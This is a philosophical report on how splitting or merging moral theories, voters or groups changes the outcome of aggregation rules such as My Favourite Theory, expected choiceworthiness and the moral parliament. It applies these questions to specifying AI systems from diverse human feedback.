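# Who counts as one claimant: splitting moral theories, people and groups when their views are aggregated for AI

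## Why the list of claimants matters

An aggregation rule takes several evaluations of the same options and returns one choice. Electoral systems use such rules, and so do philosophical accounts of how a person should act when she is unsure which moral theory is true. Each rule needs a list of claimants, which may be theories, voters or organisations. Someone decides how to divide that list into entries, and their decision can change the choice.

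*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives an example in which Sophie can kill one person to save ten, or refrain. She is 60% confident in hedonistic utilitarianism, which judges acts by the pleasure and pain they produce. Under that theory, she should kill the one. She is 40% confident in a non-consequentialist theory that forbids it. If her rule is to follow the theory she finds most likely, she kills the one. Then she learns that what she had been calling hedonistic utilitarianism covers two slightly different theories, and she finds each of them 30% likely. Both permit killing the one, so she is still 60% confident that it is permissible. But the most likely single theory is now the non-consequentialist one, at 40%, so under the same rule she refrains.

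In this report, a claimant is any entry on such a list, whether a theory, a person, an organisation or a group. Individuation means deciding whether something counts as one claimant or several.

### Theories as parties to a decision

Sophie's problem is one of moral uncertainty. A person can know every fact about how a meal came to her table and still be unsure whether eating meat is wrong. Her credence in a moral theory is the probability she gives to its being true, and her credences in rival theories sum to 1. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. Some theories only rank options, while others also specify how much better one option is than another.

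It isn't fully settled what can count as an entry on the list. *Moral Uncertainty* mostly treats entries as complete, free-standing theories, but allows that an entry could equally be a partly specified theory or a single consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. An agent could therefore divide the same set of moral views into three entries or thirty.

The book combines the entries by borrowing from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Theories stand in for individuals, choiceworthiness for individual utility, and a rule for acting under moral uncertainty for a voting rule. The analogy is close but imperfect. Voters usually count equally and theories do not, so a better comparison is weighted voting, where each ballot counts in proportion to its assigned weight. The book also points out that strategic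 voting, a constant worry in elections, is not a problem here because the decision-maker knows how each theory ranks the options, so there is no gap between a stated ranking and a true one. Nor can a theory register twice, as a person can, though a careless agent can count it twice.

### Specifications for AI systems

When developers try to align AI systems with human views, the claimants are people or groups. A specification process is any procedure that turns stakeholders' views into rules or objectives for an AI system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used example, people compare pairs of a model's outputs. Developers fit a scoring function (the reward model) to those comparisons, then train the model to score higher. In constitutional AI, the human input is instead a list of written principles.

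A more demanding proposal, guaranteed safe AI, would have a verifier produce an auditable proof that a system meets a safety specification, a mathematical description of which effects on the world are acceptable. The proof takes the specification as given. If the people the system affects disagree about which effects are acceptable, someone needs an aggregation rule to combine their views before the specification can be written.

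The choice of voting rule can change the winner even when the votes stay the same. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The head-to-head results form a cycle, so a third method, ranked pairs, discards the narrowest victory, A's over B, and elects B.

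The result can also change when the rule stays fixed and the list changes. If two of the nine BCA voters each open a second account, instant runoff still eliminates C, but B now beats A by 13 to 12, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Developers who never consciously pick a rule still end up with one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out a theorem that the standard way of fitting a reward model, given unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores it can assign, produces a model that ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would. The need for a rule also arises outside reward modeling. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, find collective decisions throughout the development of a system, starting with whether anyone should build it at all. They count everyone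 affected as a stakeholder, and they think each stakeholder group's weight may need to differ from stage to stage and should itself be decided democratically. That seems right, but someone has to define the groups before anyone can give them weights.

### Four rules

Write p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the weights of the n claimants, summing to 1. For theories these are credences.

My Favourite Theory is the rule Sophie used. Find the theory with the largest pᵢ and choose an option that it permits.

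Expected choiceworthiness is the credence-weighted average of how good each theory says an option is. If cᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a on theory i, then

EC(a) = p₁c₁(a) + p₂c₂(a) + … + pₙcₙ(a),

and the rule is to choose the option with the highest EC. The formula only makes sense if a unit of choiceworthiness on one theory is comparable with a unit on another, and philosophers dispute whether it ever is.

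Nick Bostrom first suggested the moral parliament model in 2006. In Newberry and Ord's version, described in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), each theory sends delegates to an imagined assembly in proportion to the agent's credence in it, so a theory with credence pᵢ gets pᵢN of the N seats. The delegates negotiate and then vote. The voting method is open, so no single formula determines the outcome, and Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as a family of solutions.

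The weighted Nash solution comes from bargaining theory, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to theories. It picks the option a that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ.

Here uᵢ(a) is the value of option a to claimant i, and dᵢ is the value to that claimant of the disagreement point, the outcome from which each bargainer's gains are measured. When people bargain, the disagreement point is roughly what happens if the talks fail. Bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say, and the agent has to stipulate a disagreement point.

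An example shows how differently these rules react to a split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a case with three options. The first is worth 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, the second is a compromise worth 0.7 on both, and the third is worth 0 and 1. Suppose Sophie's credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4, and the disagreement point is zero for both. My Favourite Theory selects the first option. The expected choiceworthiness of the three options is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4 (if the units are comparable), so maximising it selects the compromise. The weighted Nash solution also selects the compromise, because the Nash product is 0.7 for the compromise and zero for the other two options.

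If we next replace the first theory with two copies that have credence 0.3 each, My Favourite Theory switches from one extreme to the other. Expected choiceworthiness stays the same, since 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The Nash product also stays at 0.7, because the exponents on equal gains add. A parliament of 100 seats still has 60 delegates with the same opinion about this choice, but they now sit as two parties. Whether that matters depends on whether the voting method treats delegates as individuals or as blocs.

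### Clones, variants and weights

In that example, the two new entries were identical and had the same total weight as the old one. Real cases often lack one or both of these features.

An exact clone is a claimant that evaluates every option the same way as another claimant. A variant has a similar outlook to another claimant but evaluates at least some options differently. Whether two claimants are clones or variants can depend on how many options one considers. Sophie's two forms of utilitarianism agree about which options are permissible in the choice she faces, so they are exact clones in that respect for that choice. If they disagree in some other situation, they are variants over a lifetime of choices.

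Splitting one claimant into several is weight-preserving if their weights sum to the original weight, and weight-adding if they sum to more. Credences must sum to 1, so an agent who merely notices a finer distinction within a theory will divide the credence she already gave that theory, which preserves weight. Where every registered participant gets one full vote, dividing a participant into several adds weight.

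| | Weight-preserving split | Weight-adding split |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact clones** | *Theories:* utilitarianism at 60% becomes two copies at 30% each. *People:* an association with six votes lets its two offices cast three each, always the same way. | *Theories:* an agent enters one theory under two names at 60% each, and after rescaling it holds 75% against its rival's 25%. *People:* one person takes part in a consultation under two accounts. |
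| **Variants** | *Theories:* prioritarianism at 98% becomes 98 versions at 1% each, which differ in rare cases. *People:* the association's six votes pass to two factions with three each, which disagree on some clauses. | *Theories:* an agent who spreads credence evenly over her list swaps one of its two theories for two versions of it, and their joint share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. *People:* a firm with one seat obtains a full seat for each of two subsidiaries with somewhat different interests. |

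The prioritarian case is from *Moral Uncertainty*. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and the 98 versions differ over how much more. The second account in the top right cell is a Sybil identity, which is an extra identity controlled by someone who already takes part under another. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by taking part under more than one identity.

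For the top left cell there is an exact condition that a rule can meet or fail. Let F be a rule that takes a set of options and a list of pairs (v₁, w₁), …, (vₙ, wₙ), where vᵢ is claimant i's evaluation of every option and wᵢ > 0 is that claimant's weight. F is split-invariant if, for every list, every claimant i on it, and all positive numbers w′ and w″ with w′ + w″ = wᵢ,

F(…, (vᵢ, wᵢ), …) = F(…, (vᵢ, w′), (vᵢ, w″), …).

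The options, and the disagreement point if the rule uses one, are the same on both sides. Applying the condition repeatedly covers splits into any number of clones. Expected choiceworthiness meets the condition because w′vᵢ + w″vᵢ = wᵢvᵢ. Any rule that depends only on the total weight behind each evaluation also meets it. My Favourite Theory fails because it uses only the largest single weight and never adds weights.

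Split-invariance seems hard to object to as a requirement. When a claimant is split into exact clones that share its original weight, only how the claimants are listed changes, so if a rule then gives a different answer, that answer depends on the listing.

The other cells are harder, because a rule that ignored added weight would also have to ignore a real rise in credence, or the arrival of a second real voter who happens to agree with the first. Judging a weight-adding split therefore requires deciding whether the new entries are entitled to their weight, which the formula for F cannot settle. Extra weight can also hurt its holder. *Moral Uncertainty* gives a case with five theories and four options, using the Simpson–Kramer method, which selects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. In terms of voters, sixteen people elect option D. Four more people then join who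 share the exact ranking of one of the sixteen: C first, then D, B and A. The winner becomes B, which all five of them think worse than D. *Moral Uncertainty* rejects the method, along with every other rule that always elects the option that beats each rival head to head when there is one, because all such rules can fail in this way.

With variants, a changed result is not by itself evidence of a fault. If the people behind an association's six votes turn out to disagree, that is information about what people want, and a good rule might well respond to it. But a large swing seems objectionable when the difference that comes to light is small. In the prioritarian case, utilitarianism has the remaining 2% of credence. It becomes the favourite theory as soon as the agent lists the 98 versions of prioritarianism separately, even where all 98 oppose what utilitarianism recommends.

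### Cloning an option

Voting theorists also speak of clones, but they usually mean near-identical options on the ballot. A voting rule satisfies independence of clones if adding such options, with no new voters, does not change which kind of option wins. The shared vocabulary can cause confusion because Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, for instance, use "clone independence" for a property of duplicated theories.

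*Moral Uncertainty* describes a trolley case in which splitting one option into two changes which option wins. An agent can do nothing while a train kills five people, flick a switch so that it kills one, or push a man into its path. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism and 30% in each of two Kantian theories, both of which rank doing nothing first. A credence-weighted Borda rule scores each option by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Under this rule, flicking the switch wins with 50 points to 40 for doing nothing. Now suppose the agent can flick the switch to the left or to the right, with no moral difference between them. Each way of flicking still scores 50, but doing nothing rises to 60, so the agent lets five people die.

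Adding the second direction doesn't change the verdict of My Favourite Theory. Utilitarianism is still the favourite at 40%, so flicking the switch either way is permitted. But if the two Kantian theories are entered as one, at 60%, the verdict changes to doing nothing. The Borda rule gives the same result however theories are split, because it sums over credences. Duplicating an option can still change its result, so neither kind of robustness guarantees the other.

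We can fix the problem for options by giving each one a size, so that flicking left and flicking right share the size that flicking the switch had as a single option. The scores then stay the same when the option is divided. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord say they cannot see how to rescue My Favourite Theory in the same way, probably because theories already have sizes, which are their credences. Dividing a theory also divides its credence, but this doesn't help a rule that follows only the theory with the most credence.

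In work on AI training, "clone" almost always refers to options. Halpern and colleagues, for example, are concerned with paraphrases of one answer, which can distort a reward model when many of them are among the candidates. Merging those paraphrases does not stop an annotator with two accounts from being counted twice.

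## One theory becomes two: My Favourite Theory

Edward Gracely proposed My Favourite Theory in 1996, in one of the earliest modern papers on moral uncertainty. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already live by something like it, in that they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to do what that theory requires. The rule also needs no exchange rate between units of value on different theories, and such rates are hard to find. If a unit of average well-being counts the same as a unit of total well-being, average utilitarianism will have almost no influence compared with total utilitarianism in most choices. Gustafsson thinks any other rate is arbitrary and even less plausible.

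But anyone who uses the rule has to decide where one theory ends and the next begins. Sophie's two lists show why this matters.

| Sophie's list | Credences | Favourite | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two theories | Non-consequentialism 40%, utilitarianism 60% | Utilitarianism | Kill one to save ten |
| Three theories | Non-consequentialism 40%, two forms of utilitarianism 30% each | Non-consequentialism | Refrain |

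The reversal depends on how evenly her 60% divides. If one form of utilitarianism had 45% and the other 15%, the larger form would still be her favourite theory. The verdict changes only when the larger form falls below 40%. If Sophie then notices that her non-consequentialism also covers two theories, at 20% each, the two forms of utilitarianism lead with 30% each, and the verdict changes back to killing the one.

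A split can also strengthen a theory. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), an artificial agent lets moral theories vote on what it does. In one example, a trolley case, the agent has 40% credence in deontology and 60% in utilitarianism. Under one version of the scheme, each theory has a voting budget proportional to its credence, and casting v votes uses up v² of that budget. The votes are then proportional to the square roots of the credences, about 0.63 to 0.77, so flicking the switch wins with 55% of the vote. If deontology is split into two theories with 20% credence each, they cast 0.89 votes between them, and leaving the switch alone wins with nearly 54%. The paper's analysis therefore covers only a different version, which applies the credences to the votes instead of the budgets. In that version, a split changes nothing as long as the new theories have the same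 preferences as the old one.

### A test for when two theories are one

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman's *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014) is the most thorough defence of the rule. It had to deal with ties, which splitting makes more common. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of John, who is evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either of his tied favourites at any time, he may sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's amendment, he may follow a tied theory only if he has not violated it more recently than the others. When the favourite permits everything, they let the next most credible theory decide.

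They proposed a test for individuating theories, which Gustafsson later named the Principle of Fine-Grained Individuation. An agent should treat two theories as one if and only if she is certain that she will never face a choice where their prescriptions differ.

Sophie can apply this test. If she is certain that her two forms of utilitarianism will agree about every choice she will ever face, she counts them as one theory, at 60%, and kills the one. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that they will disagree about something in twenty years' time, she counts them separately and does not kill the one today.

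The test removes the arbitrariness, because what Sophie believes about her future choices settles how many theories she has. It also sorts theories into groups that don't overlap. If she is certain that theory A never differs from B, and that B never differs from C, she must be certain that A never differs from C. A looser test, such as "they almost always agree", would not have this property, because in a long chain of theories each could almost always agree with the next while the first and last agreed about very little. This is a good reason to require certainty, but few pairs of theories will meet that standard.

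### Tracy's two per cent

*Moral Uncertainty* uses this in the case of the 98 versions of prioritarianism. The agent, Tracy, can allocate resources to produce either a larger total benefit distributed unequally, which utilitarianism favours, or a slightly smaller total distributed equally, which all 98 versions favour. She doesn't know prioritarianism's exact weighting function, meaning how quickly the value of a benefit falls as the recipient becomes better off. The function makes a difference only in some very rare cases, but she can't be certain of never facing one. Under the test, she must therefore list the versions separately and follow utilitarianism, although her credence in it is only 2%.

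Two versions of a theory can agree about one choice and disagree about a later one. Suppose one prioritarian theory values a person's life at the square root of her well-being, and another at the cube root. Tracy can leave two people with 100 and 25 units of well-being, or with 60 each. The totals are 125 and 120, so utilitarianism favours the unequal option. The square-root theory favours the equal option, by 15.5 to 15, and so does the cube-root theory, by 7.83 to 7.57. If the equal option instead gives each person 55, the cube-root theory still favours it, by 7.61 to 7.57, but the square-root theory favours the unequal option, by 15 to 14.8. If Tracy thinks she might face this second choice later, she has to treat these as two theories when she makes the first.

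The example does not depend on the number 98. If Tracy spread her credence over a continuous range of weighting functions, each exact function would have a credence of zero, and utilitarianism would win with any positive credence.

The same thing can happen to more familiar moral views. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, imagines an agent with 99% credence in some form of commonsense morality and 1% in classical utilitarianism. She is unsure how wrong it is to break a promise, whether an abortion at five months is wrong, and whether her obligations to her children are twice or five times as strong as those to strangers. If she were evenly split on seven independent yes-or-no questions, her 99% would be divided among 128 theories, each with less than 0.8%. Under My Favourite Theory, she would then have to do whatever utilitarianism recommends, even when every commonsense theory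 on her list opposed it.

Utilitarianism wins here only because the example treats it as fully specified. Sophie's version of it wasn't, and someone who had read about rival accounts of well-being could divide her own version much further. The rule favours whichever theory the agent has the fewest open questions about, which could be the one she has thought about least.

### Counting support for options

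One natural response is to choose the option most likely to be permissible, rather than follow the theory most likely to be true. This rule is called My Favourite Option. Splitting a theory doesn't affect the rule, because it adds up the credences of all the theories that permit an option. Killing the one is 60% likely to be permissible on both of Sophie's lists, and Tracy's equal distribution is 98% likely to be permissible. If an agent merged all the theories that agree about the choice in front of her, My Favourite Theory would become My Favourite Option, at least where each theory permits only one option.

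MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject this rule too, because it ignores how much is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the problem with a case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, and B and C are equally likely to be the cure, then B and C each have an expected value of 0 and A has 90. She should obviously prescribe A. But A is certain not to be the best drug, so she would never prescribe it if she followed a rule of choosing the option most likely to be right. My Favourite Theory also goes wrong in cases of moral uncertainty with this structure, where one option is slightly wrong according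 to both of two theories and each alternative is extremely wrong according to one of them.

Gustafsson raises a different objection, that My Favourite Option is open to value pumps. A value pump is a series of trades that each look right under the agent's rule but together leave her with something worse than she started with, according to every theory she has any credence in.

Suppose she has a credence of one third in each of three theories, which rank three charities ABC, BCA and CAB. She is about to give £1,000 to A when someone offers to redirect the money to C. Two of the three theories rank C above A, so she accepts. She then gets an offer to move the money from C to B, and accepts because two theories rank B above C. Finally, she can move it back to A for a £10 fee, which comes out of the donation. Two theories rank A above B, and the fee is too small to change that, so she pays. She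 now gives £990 to A, which is worse than giving £1,000 to A according to all three theories. If she had slightly more credence in one theory and followed it, she would have stopped at the charity it ranks first.

She could escape this pump by looking ahead. If a refusal ends the offers, she can see that moving the money to B would lead to £990 for A, which two theories rank below C, so she stops at C. *Moral Uncertainty* is sceptical about how much value pumps prove, and it treats whether an agent should foresee her later choices as a separate question from which rule she should follow. Gustafsson thinks minimal backward reasoning is enough to rebut the defence that agents can avoid value pumps by regulating their own choices.

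### Gustafsson's dilemma

Gustafsson's 2022 reply to Tracy's case considers two reasons why it might seem wrong for her to follow utilitarianism. The first is that the equal distribution is much more likely to be right. An objection based on this reason relies on My Favourite Option, which is vulnerable to value pumps. The second is that the 98 versions of prioritarianism belong together. If they do, there is a favoured way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. Prioritarianism would then count as one theory, at 98%, and Tracy would choose the equal distribution. Gustafsson concludes that the objection to My Favourite Theory fails either way.

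Gustafsson also considers two replies a critic might make. The first is only that a theory with a minuscule credence should not decide what an agent does. He regards this as a weaker form of My Favourite Option that leads to the same cycles, just as requiring a supermajority makes voting paradoxes rarer but does not eliminate them. The second is that My Favourite Theory is biased against theories with an arbitrary element, such as a weighting function, because no exact version of them is likely to get much credence. He answers that arbitrariness is a defect in a moral theory, so the bias may be justified.

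The reply about arbitrariness seems weak. Tracy can take the arbitrariness of prioritarianism into account when she sets her credences, and she still gives the whole family of prioritarian theories 98%, so there's no reason to penalise them for it again.

His reply about minuscule credences is better, though it needs more detail. The maxim "never choose an option over another if 98% of your credence is against it" hardly ever produces a cycle by itself. Any consistent ranking must disagree with at least one step of a cycle, so if every step has 98% support, the cycle must contain at least 50 options. But the maxim leaves most choices open, so Tracy would need another rule for those. If she uses My Favourite Theory, a cycle can arise with only three options. Suppose utilitarianism, her favourite, ranks them XYZ, 49 versions of prioritarianism rank them ZXY, and the other 49 rank them YZX.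 Utilitarianism puts X above Y and Y above Z, and only 49% of her credence opposes either judgement, so the maxim allows both. But all 98 versions of prioritarianism put Z above X, so the maxim overrules utilitarianism on that pair, which creates a cycle.

The dilemma isn't exhaustive, though, because someone could think Tracy's verdict is wrong on the ground that the equal distribution has the higher expected choiceworthiness. That judgement doesn't depend on grouping theories or on which option is most likely to be right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord are in this position. In an earlier, unpublished reply, Gustafsson suggested that their argument needed the principle that a conscientious person never does what she is almost certain is wrong when she is almost certain that an alternative is right. They deny relying on this principle, and point out that it is inconsistent with the rule they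 defend, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. If the theories share a unit of value, and the same amount is at stake on every version of prioritarianism, the equal distribution has the higher expected choiceworthiness unless the stakes on utilitarianism are at least 49 times as high. With a fixed exchange rate, each option also has a single expected value, so the choices can't form a cycle.

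Defenders of My Favourite Theory will say that this assumes exactly the comparisons their rule was meant to avoid. That is a fair reply, since *Moral Uncertainty* presents Tracy's case on the assumption that no comparisons are possible. And without comparisons the dilemma is much harder to escape. The credence-weighted Borda rule ignores how theories are split, but when there are only two options it picks the one with more credence behind it, so the three charity trades would work against it too. Rules that rescale each theory to have the same range or variance over the available options do the same. (The moral parliament's supporters claim that it avoids the problem as well, which depends on how its delegates vote.)

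The other half of the dilemma, about grouping, is less secure than it looks. Tracy's 98 versions may obviously belong together even if no general principle explains why. My Favourite Theory needs a principle that covers all cases, whereas Tracy's critics need only a judgement about one. Such a principle is hard to find. Taking the square root of well-being means raising it to the power 0.5, and a power of 1 gives utilitarianism. A theory that uses the power 0.99 is prioritarian in name, but it agrees with utilitarianism that 100 and 25 is better than 60 each. Grouping all the prioritarian theories together without utilitarianism would therefore unite theories that often disagree and separate utilitarianism from some it hardly ever disagrees with. Grouping theories by how similar their verdicts are would put the boundary somewhere else, but it isn't clear where.

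### Merging theories that can be compared

Tarsney offers a principle of this kind, which he calls coarse-grained My Favourite Theory. An agent first sorts her theories into comparability classes, each of which is the largest set of theories whose values she can compare from what the theories themselves claim. She then combines the theories within each class and follows the class in which she has the most credence.

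In his simplest example of a comparison, Alice is divided between a theory on which only pleasure has value and another on which both pleasure and beauty do. The two theories give the same account of why pleasure is valuable, so a unit of pleasure has the same value on both. All other values can then be compared across the theories by measuring them against pleasure.

If Sophie's two forms of utilitarianism are comparable in this way, they form a single class with 60% of her credence. Tracy's versions of prioritarianism would likewise form a class with 98% of hers. *Moral Uncertainty* objects that we can suppose that none of Tracy's theories are comparable, in which case she would again follow utilitarianism, despite giving it 2% credence.

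There is some reason to accept this supposition. The square-root and cube-root theories can agree completely about what well-being is, but the value of an extra unit of it on one theory, relative to its value on the other, changes with how well off the recipient already is. There is therefore no obvious level of well-being at which to equate the two theories' values. If we do find a way to compare these theories, it may well let us compare utilitarianism with them too. Tracy would then have a single comparability class and could decide by maximising expected choiceworthiness alone.

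Coarse-grained My Favourite Theory is also sensitive to some splits. Suppose Sophie's two forms of utilitarianism differ only about why pleasure matters. On one, its value is a basic fact that doesn't depend on anyone's mind, and on the other, it comes from the conventions of a moral community. Both prescribe the same acts in every situation, so Gustafsson and Torpman's test treats them as one theory. But Tarsney holds that when theories explain the value of pleasure differently, we no longer have a reason to equate a unit of pleasure on one with a unit on the other. Unless something else connects them, the two forms fall into separate classes with 30% each. This reverses Sophie's decision, and she refrains from killing the one, even though the two forms disagree only about the foundations of ethics.

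Tarsney allows a third theory to make two others comparable, which can have surprisingly large effects. Imagine an agent with 40% credence in a Kantian theory, 35% in a theory that values only pleasure and 25% in one that values only beauty, none of which she can compare. She follows the Kantian theory. Then she moves one percentage point of credence from it to a theory that values both pleasure and beauty, and that fully agrees with each of the others about the good they share. This theory sets an exchange rate between pleasure and beauty, so the three non-Kantian theories form a single class with 61% credence. That class now determines her choices, because the Kantian theory has only 39%.

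Tarsney treats coarse-grained My Favourite Theory as a fallback for cases where theories can't be compared. He thinks its main drawback is that it doesn't let an agent hedge between very different theories. Someone divided between utilitarianism and Kantianism in a trolley case would ignore the number of lives at stake if she had slightly more credence in the Kantian class of theories. He also describes a coarse-grained My Favourite Option, which adds up the credences of the classes that permit each option. This assumes that permissibility means the same thing in every theory, though demanding theories permit far fewer options than lenient ones. Merging comparable theories is also useful in rules that rescale theories before combining them.

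### Why Gustafsson gave up the rule

Gustafsson still thinks the individuation objection fails, but he abandons My Favourite Theory in the same paper for another reason. Suppose an agent is evenly divided between two theories and knows that a new philosophical argument will soon move her to 60:40 in favour of one of them, but she doesn't know which. She will then choose between two options. The first is worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and the second is worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she always takes the first option.

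She thinks that if one of the theories is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it. The expected value of her plan on that theory is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and it is the same on the other theory. Always taking the safe option would give her 4 on both, so her rule commits her to a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory she has any credence in. Showing this doesn't require comparing value between theories.

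My Favourite Option fails in the same case, as do the Borda rule and the methods that rescale each theory over the available options. This considerably weakens Gustafsson's reply about Tracy, because he faulted My Favourite Option for going wrong over a sequence of choices, and My Favourite Theory does too. He tentatively suggests that maximising expected value may be the best approach even if the exchange rates are arbitrary, since keeping to any fixed set of rates avoids the problem. He also leaves open the possibility that it is irrational to have credence in more than one moral theory.

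Expected choiceworthiness also raises the question of when two theories count as one. If all theories use the same scale of value, two forms of utilitarianism could rank every option identically, but with twice as much at stake on one of them. Gustafsson and Torpman's test would merge them because their prescriptions never differ, but merging them can change the result under a rule that takes stakes into account. Suppose killing the one is better by 1 on ordinary utilitarianism, and refraining is better by 2 on the non-consequentialist theory. With Sophie's original credences, refraining wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If half of her 60% goes to the form of utilitarianism with doubled stakes, killing the one wins by 0.9 to 0.8. Expected choiceworthiness is still split-invariant, since the two forms evaluate options differently and so aren't exact clones. But Sophie has to divide her credence between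 them, and Gustafsson finds it hard to see what argument could support one division over another.

### What makes two theories different

Later work suggests that the definition of a moral theory matters beyond My Favourite Theory. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that on some reasonable and very minimal definitions, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and every rule for moral uncertainty has pathological results.

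Seidel (2026), in *How to make progress in moral theory*, distinguishes two ways of telling theories apart while criticising Martin Peterson's attempt to combine utilitarian and duty-based ethics. Theories are extensionally different if, in some possible situation, they give different verdicts on whether an act is right. They are substantively different if they differ on which features make acts right. Seidel points out that we usually want a moral theory to explain its verdicts as well as get them right, which favours the substantive standard.

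Neither standard helps My Favourite Theory much. The extensional standard covers every possible situation, including those the agent is certain she will never face, so it separates even more theories than Gustafsson and Torpman's test. The substantive standard can separate theories that agree about every act, so a favourite theory could lose its place because philosophers had found two explanations for the same verdicts.

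Seidel also insists that "utilitarianism" and "deontology" name classes of theories. If so, Sophie's 60% was never credence in a single theory, even before she noticed the distinction. She could follow her favourite class instead, but she would have to choose which classes to compare. Hedonistic act utilitarianism, for example, belongs to the class of utilitarian theories, the wider class of consequentialist theories and the narrower class of hedonistic utilitarian theories, and her credence in each class can be very different.

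## Delegates who vote one by one: the moral parliament

Sophie wouldn't have to choose between classes of theories if she used a moral parliament, in which each percentage point of her credence in a theory becomes one delegate. Newberry and Ord claim that it then hardly matters how she groups the delegates. They describe My Favourite Theory as a parliament whose largest party has absolute power. Its decisions depend on how the delegates are divided into parties, which doesn't seem to matter when votes are counted individually.

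### Kira's Dinner

In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry for dinner. The pie would be best for her welfare and the curry worst. She divides her credence among four views, three of which are forms of utilitarianism. Human Welfare counts only humans, Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but not clams, and Animal Welfare counts humans, pigs and clams. The fourth view, No Pork, is a deontological rule against ever eating pork.

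| View | Kira's credence | What it allows her to order |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | Only the pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | Only the linguine |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | Only the curry |
| No Pork | 20% | The linguine or the curry |

Under My Favourite Theory, Kira should order the pie. Under My Favourite Option, she should order the linguine, which is 50% likely to be permissible. Expected choiceworthiness needs numbers that the example doesn't supply, but Newberry and Ord think it would probably favour the curry. On Human Welfare, little more than Kira's enjoyment is at stake, whereas the other views give much weightier reasons against the pie and, in one case, the linguine.

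The parliament has 100 delegates, divided 40, 30, 10 and 20. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. After they vote, a lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

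The lottery gives even a large majority a reason to bargain. In an ordinary vote, a party with 51 of 100 delegates can ignore the other 49. Under the lottery, those 49 votes create a 49% chance of an outcome the majority may strongly dislike, so the majority benefits from making concessions that win some of them over.

But a lottery could also select an option that almost every delegate opposes. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. This wouldn't work in a real parliament, because the delegates would eventually notice, but the agent can stipulate what imaginary delegates believe.

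Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, since none of the delegates strongly object to it. This is easiest to defend if there are other motions on the agenda. The Human Welfare delegates have little at stake over dinner, so they might give up the pie in return for votes on something they care about more. If dinner is the only motion, the other delegates have much less to offer them. The 40 Human Welfare delegates might then vote for the pie and the 30 Vertebrate Welfare delegates for the linguine. The ten Animal Welfare delegates might persuade the 20 No Pork delegates, who accept either alternative, to join them in voting for the curry. The pie would win by 40 votes to 30 and 30, although 60 delegates consider it impermissible. Those 60 could stop it by uniting behind one dish, but they believe a lottery will decide, and in a lottery the pie has a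 40% chance however they divide their votes.

### Ninety delegates, or ten groups of nine

Newberry and Ord illustrate their claim about individuation with an agent who has 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. They say we needn't worry whether utilitarianism has 90 delegates or ten varieties of it have nine each, if the varieties agree on the choice. Under that condition, they are right about the count, because utilitarianism wins by 90 to 10 either way. My Favourite Theory, however, would follow egoism once the agent listed the varieties separately.

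Kira's three forms of utilitarianism don't satisfy the proviso, because each permits a different dish. If she enters them as one theory with 80 delegates, she has to work out how those delegates would vote. She could have them all follow the most credible form, in which case all 80 vote for the pie.

Kira could also average over the three forms, since they agree about the value of human welfare. Suppose the pie is one unit better for her than the linguine, and the linguine is one unit better than the curry, which we set at 0. She gives half of her utilitarian credence to counting the harm to the pig, and an eighth to counting the harm to the clams. If the harm is six units to the pig and four to the clams, the pie averages 2 − 3 = −1 and the linguine averages 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the delegates vote for the linguine. If the harm to the clams is ten units instead, the linguine averages 1 − 1.25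 = −0.25 and they vote for the curry. The 80 delegates could vote for any of the three dishes, depending on how she combines the forms and how much clams suffer.

This isn't necessarily a fault in the parliament, because the three views disagree about what Kira should eat and merging them hides the disagreement. The parliament also gives Kira a natural point at which to stop dividing her theories, which My Favourite Theory doesn't. Once the delegates under each name agree about the choice, dividing them further won't change how anyone votes.

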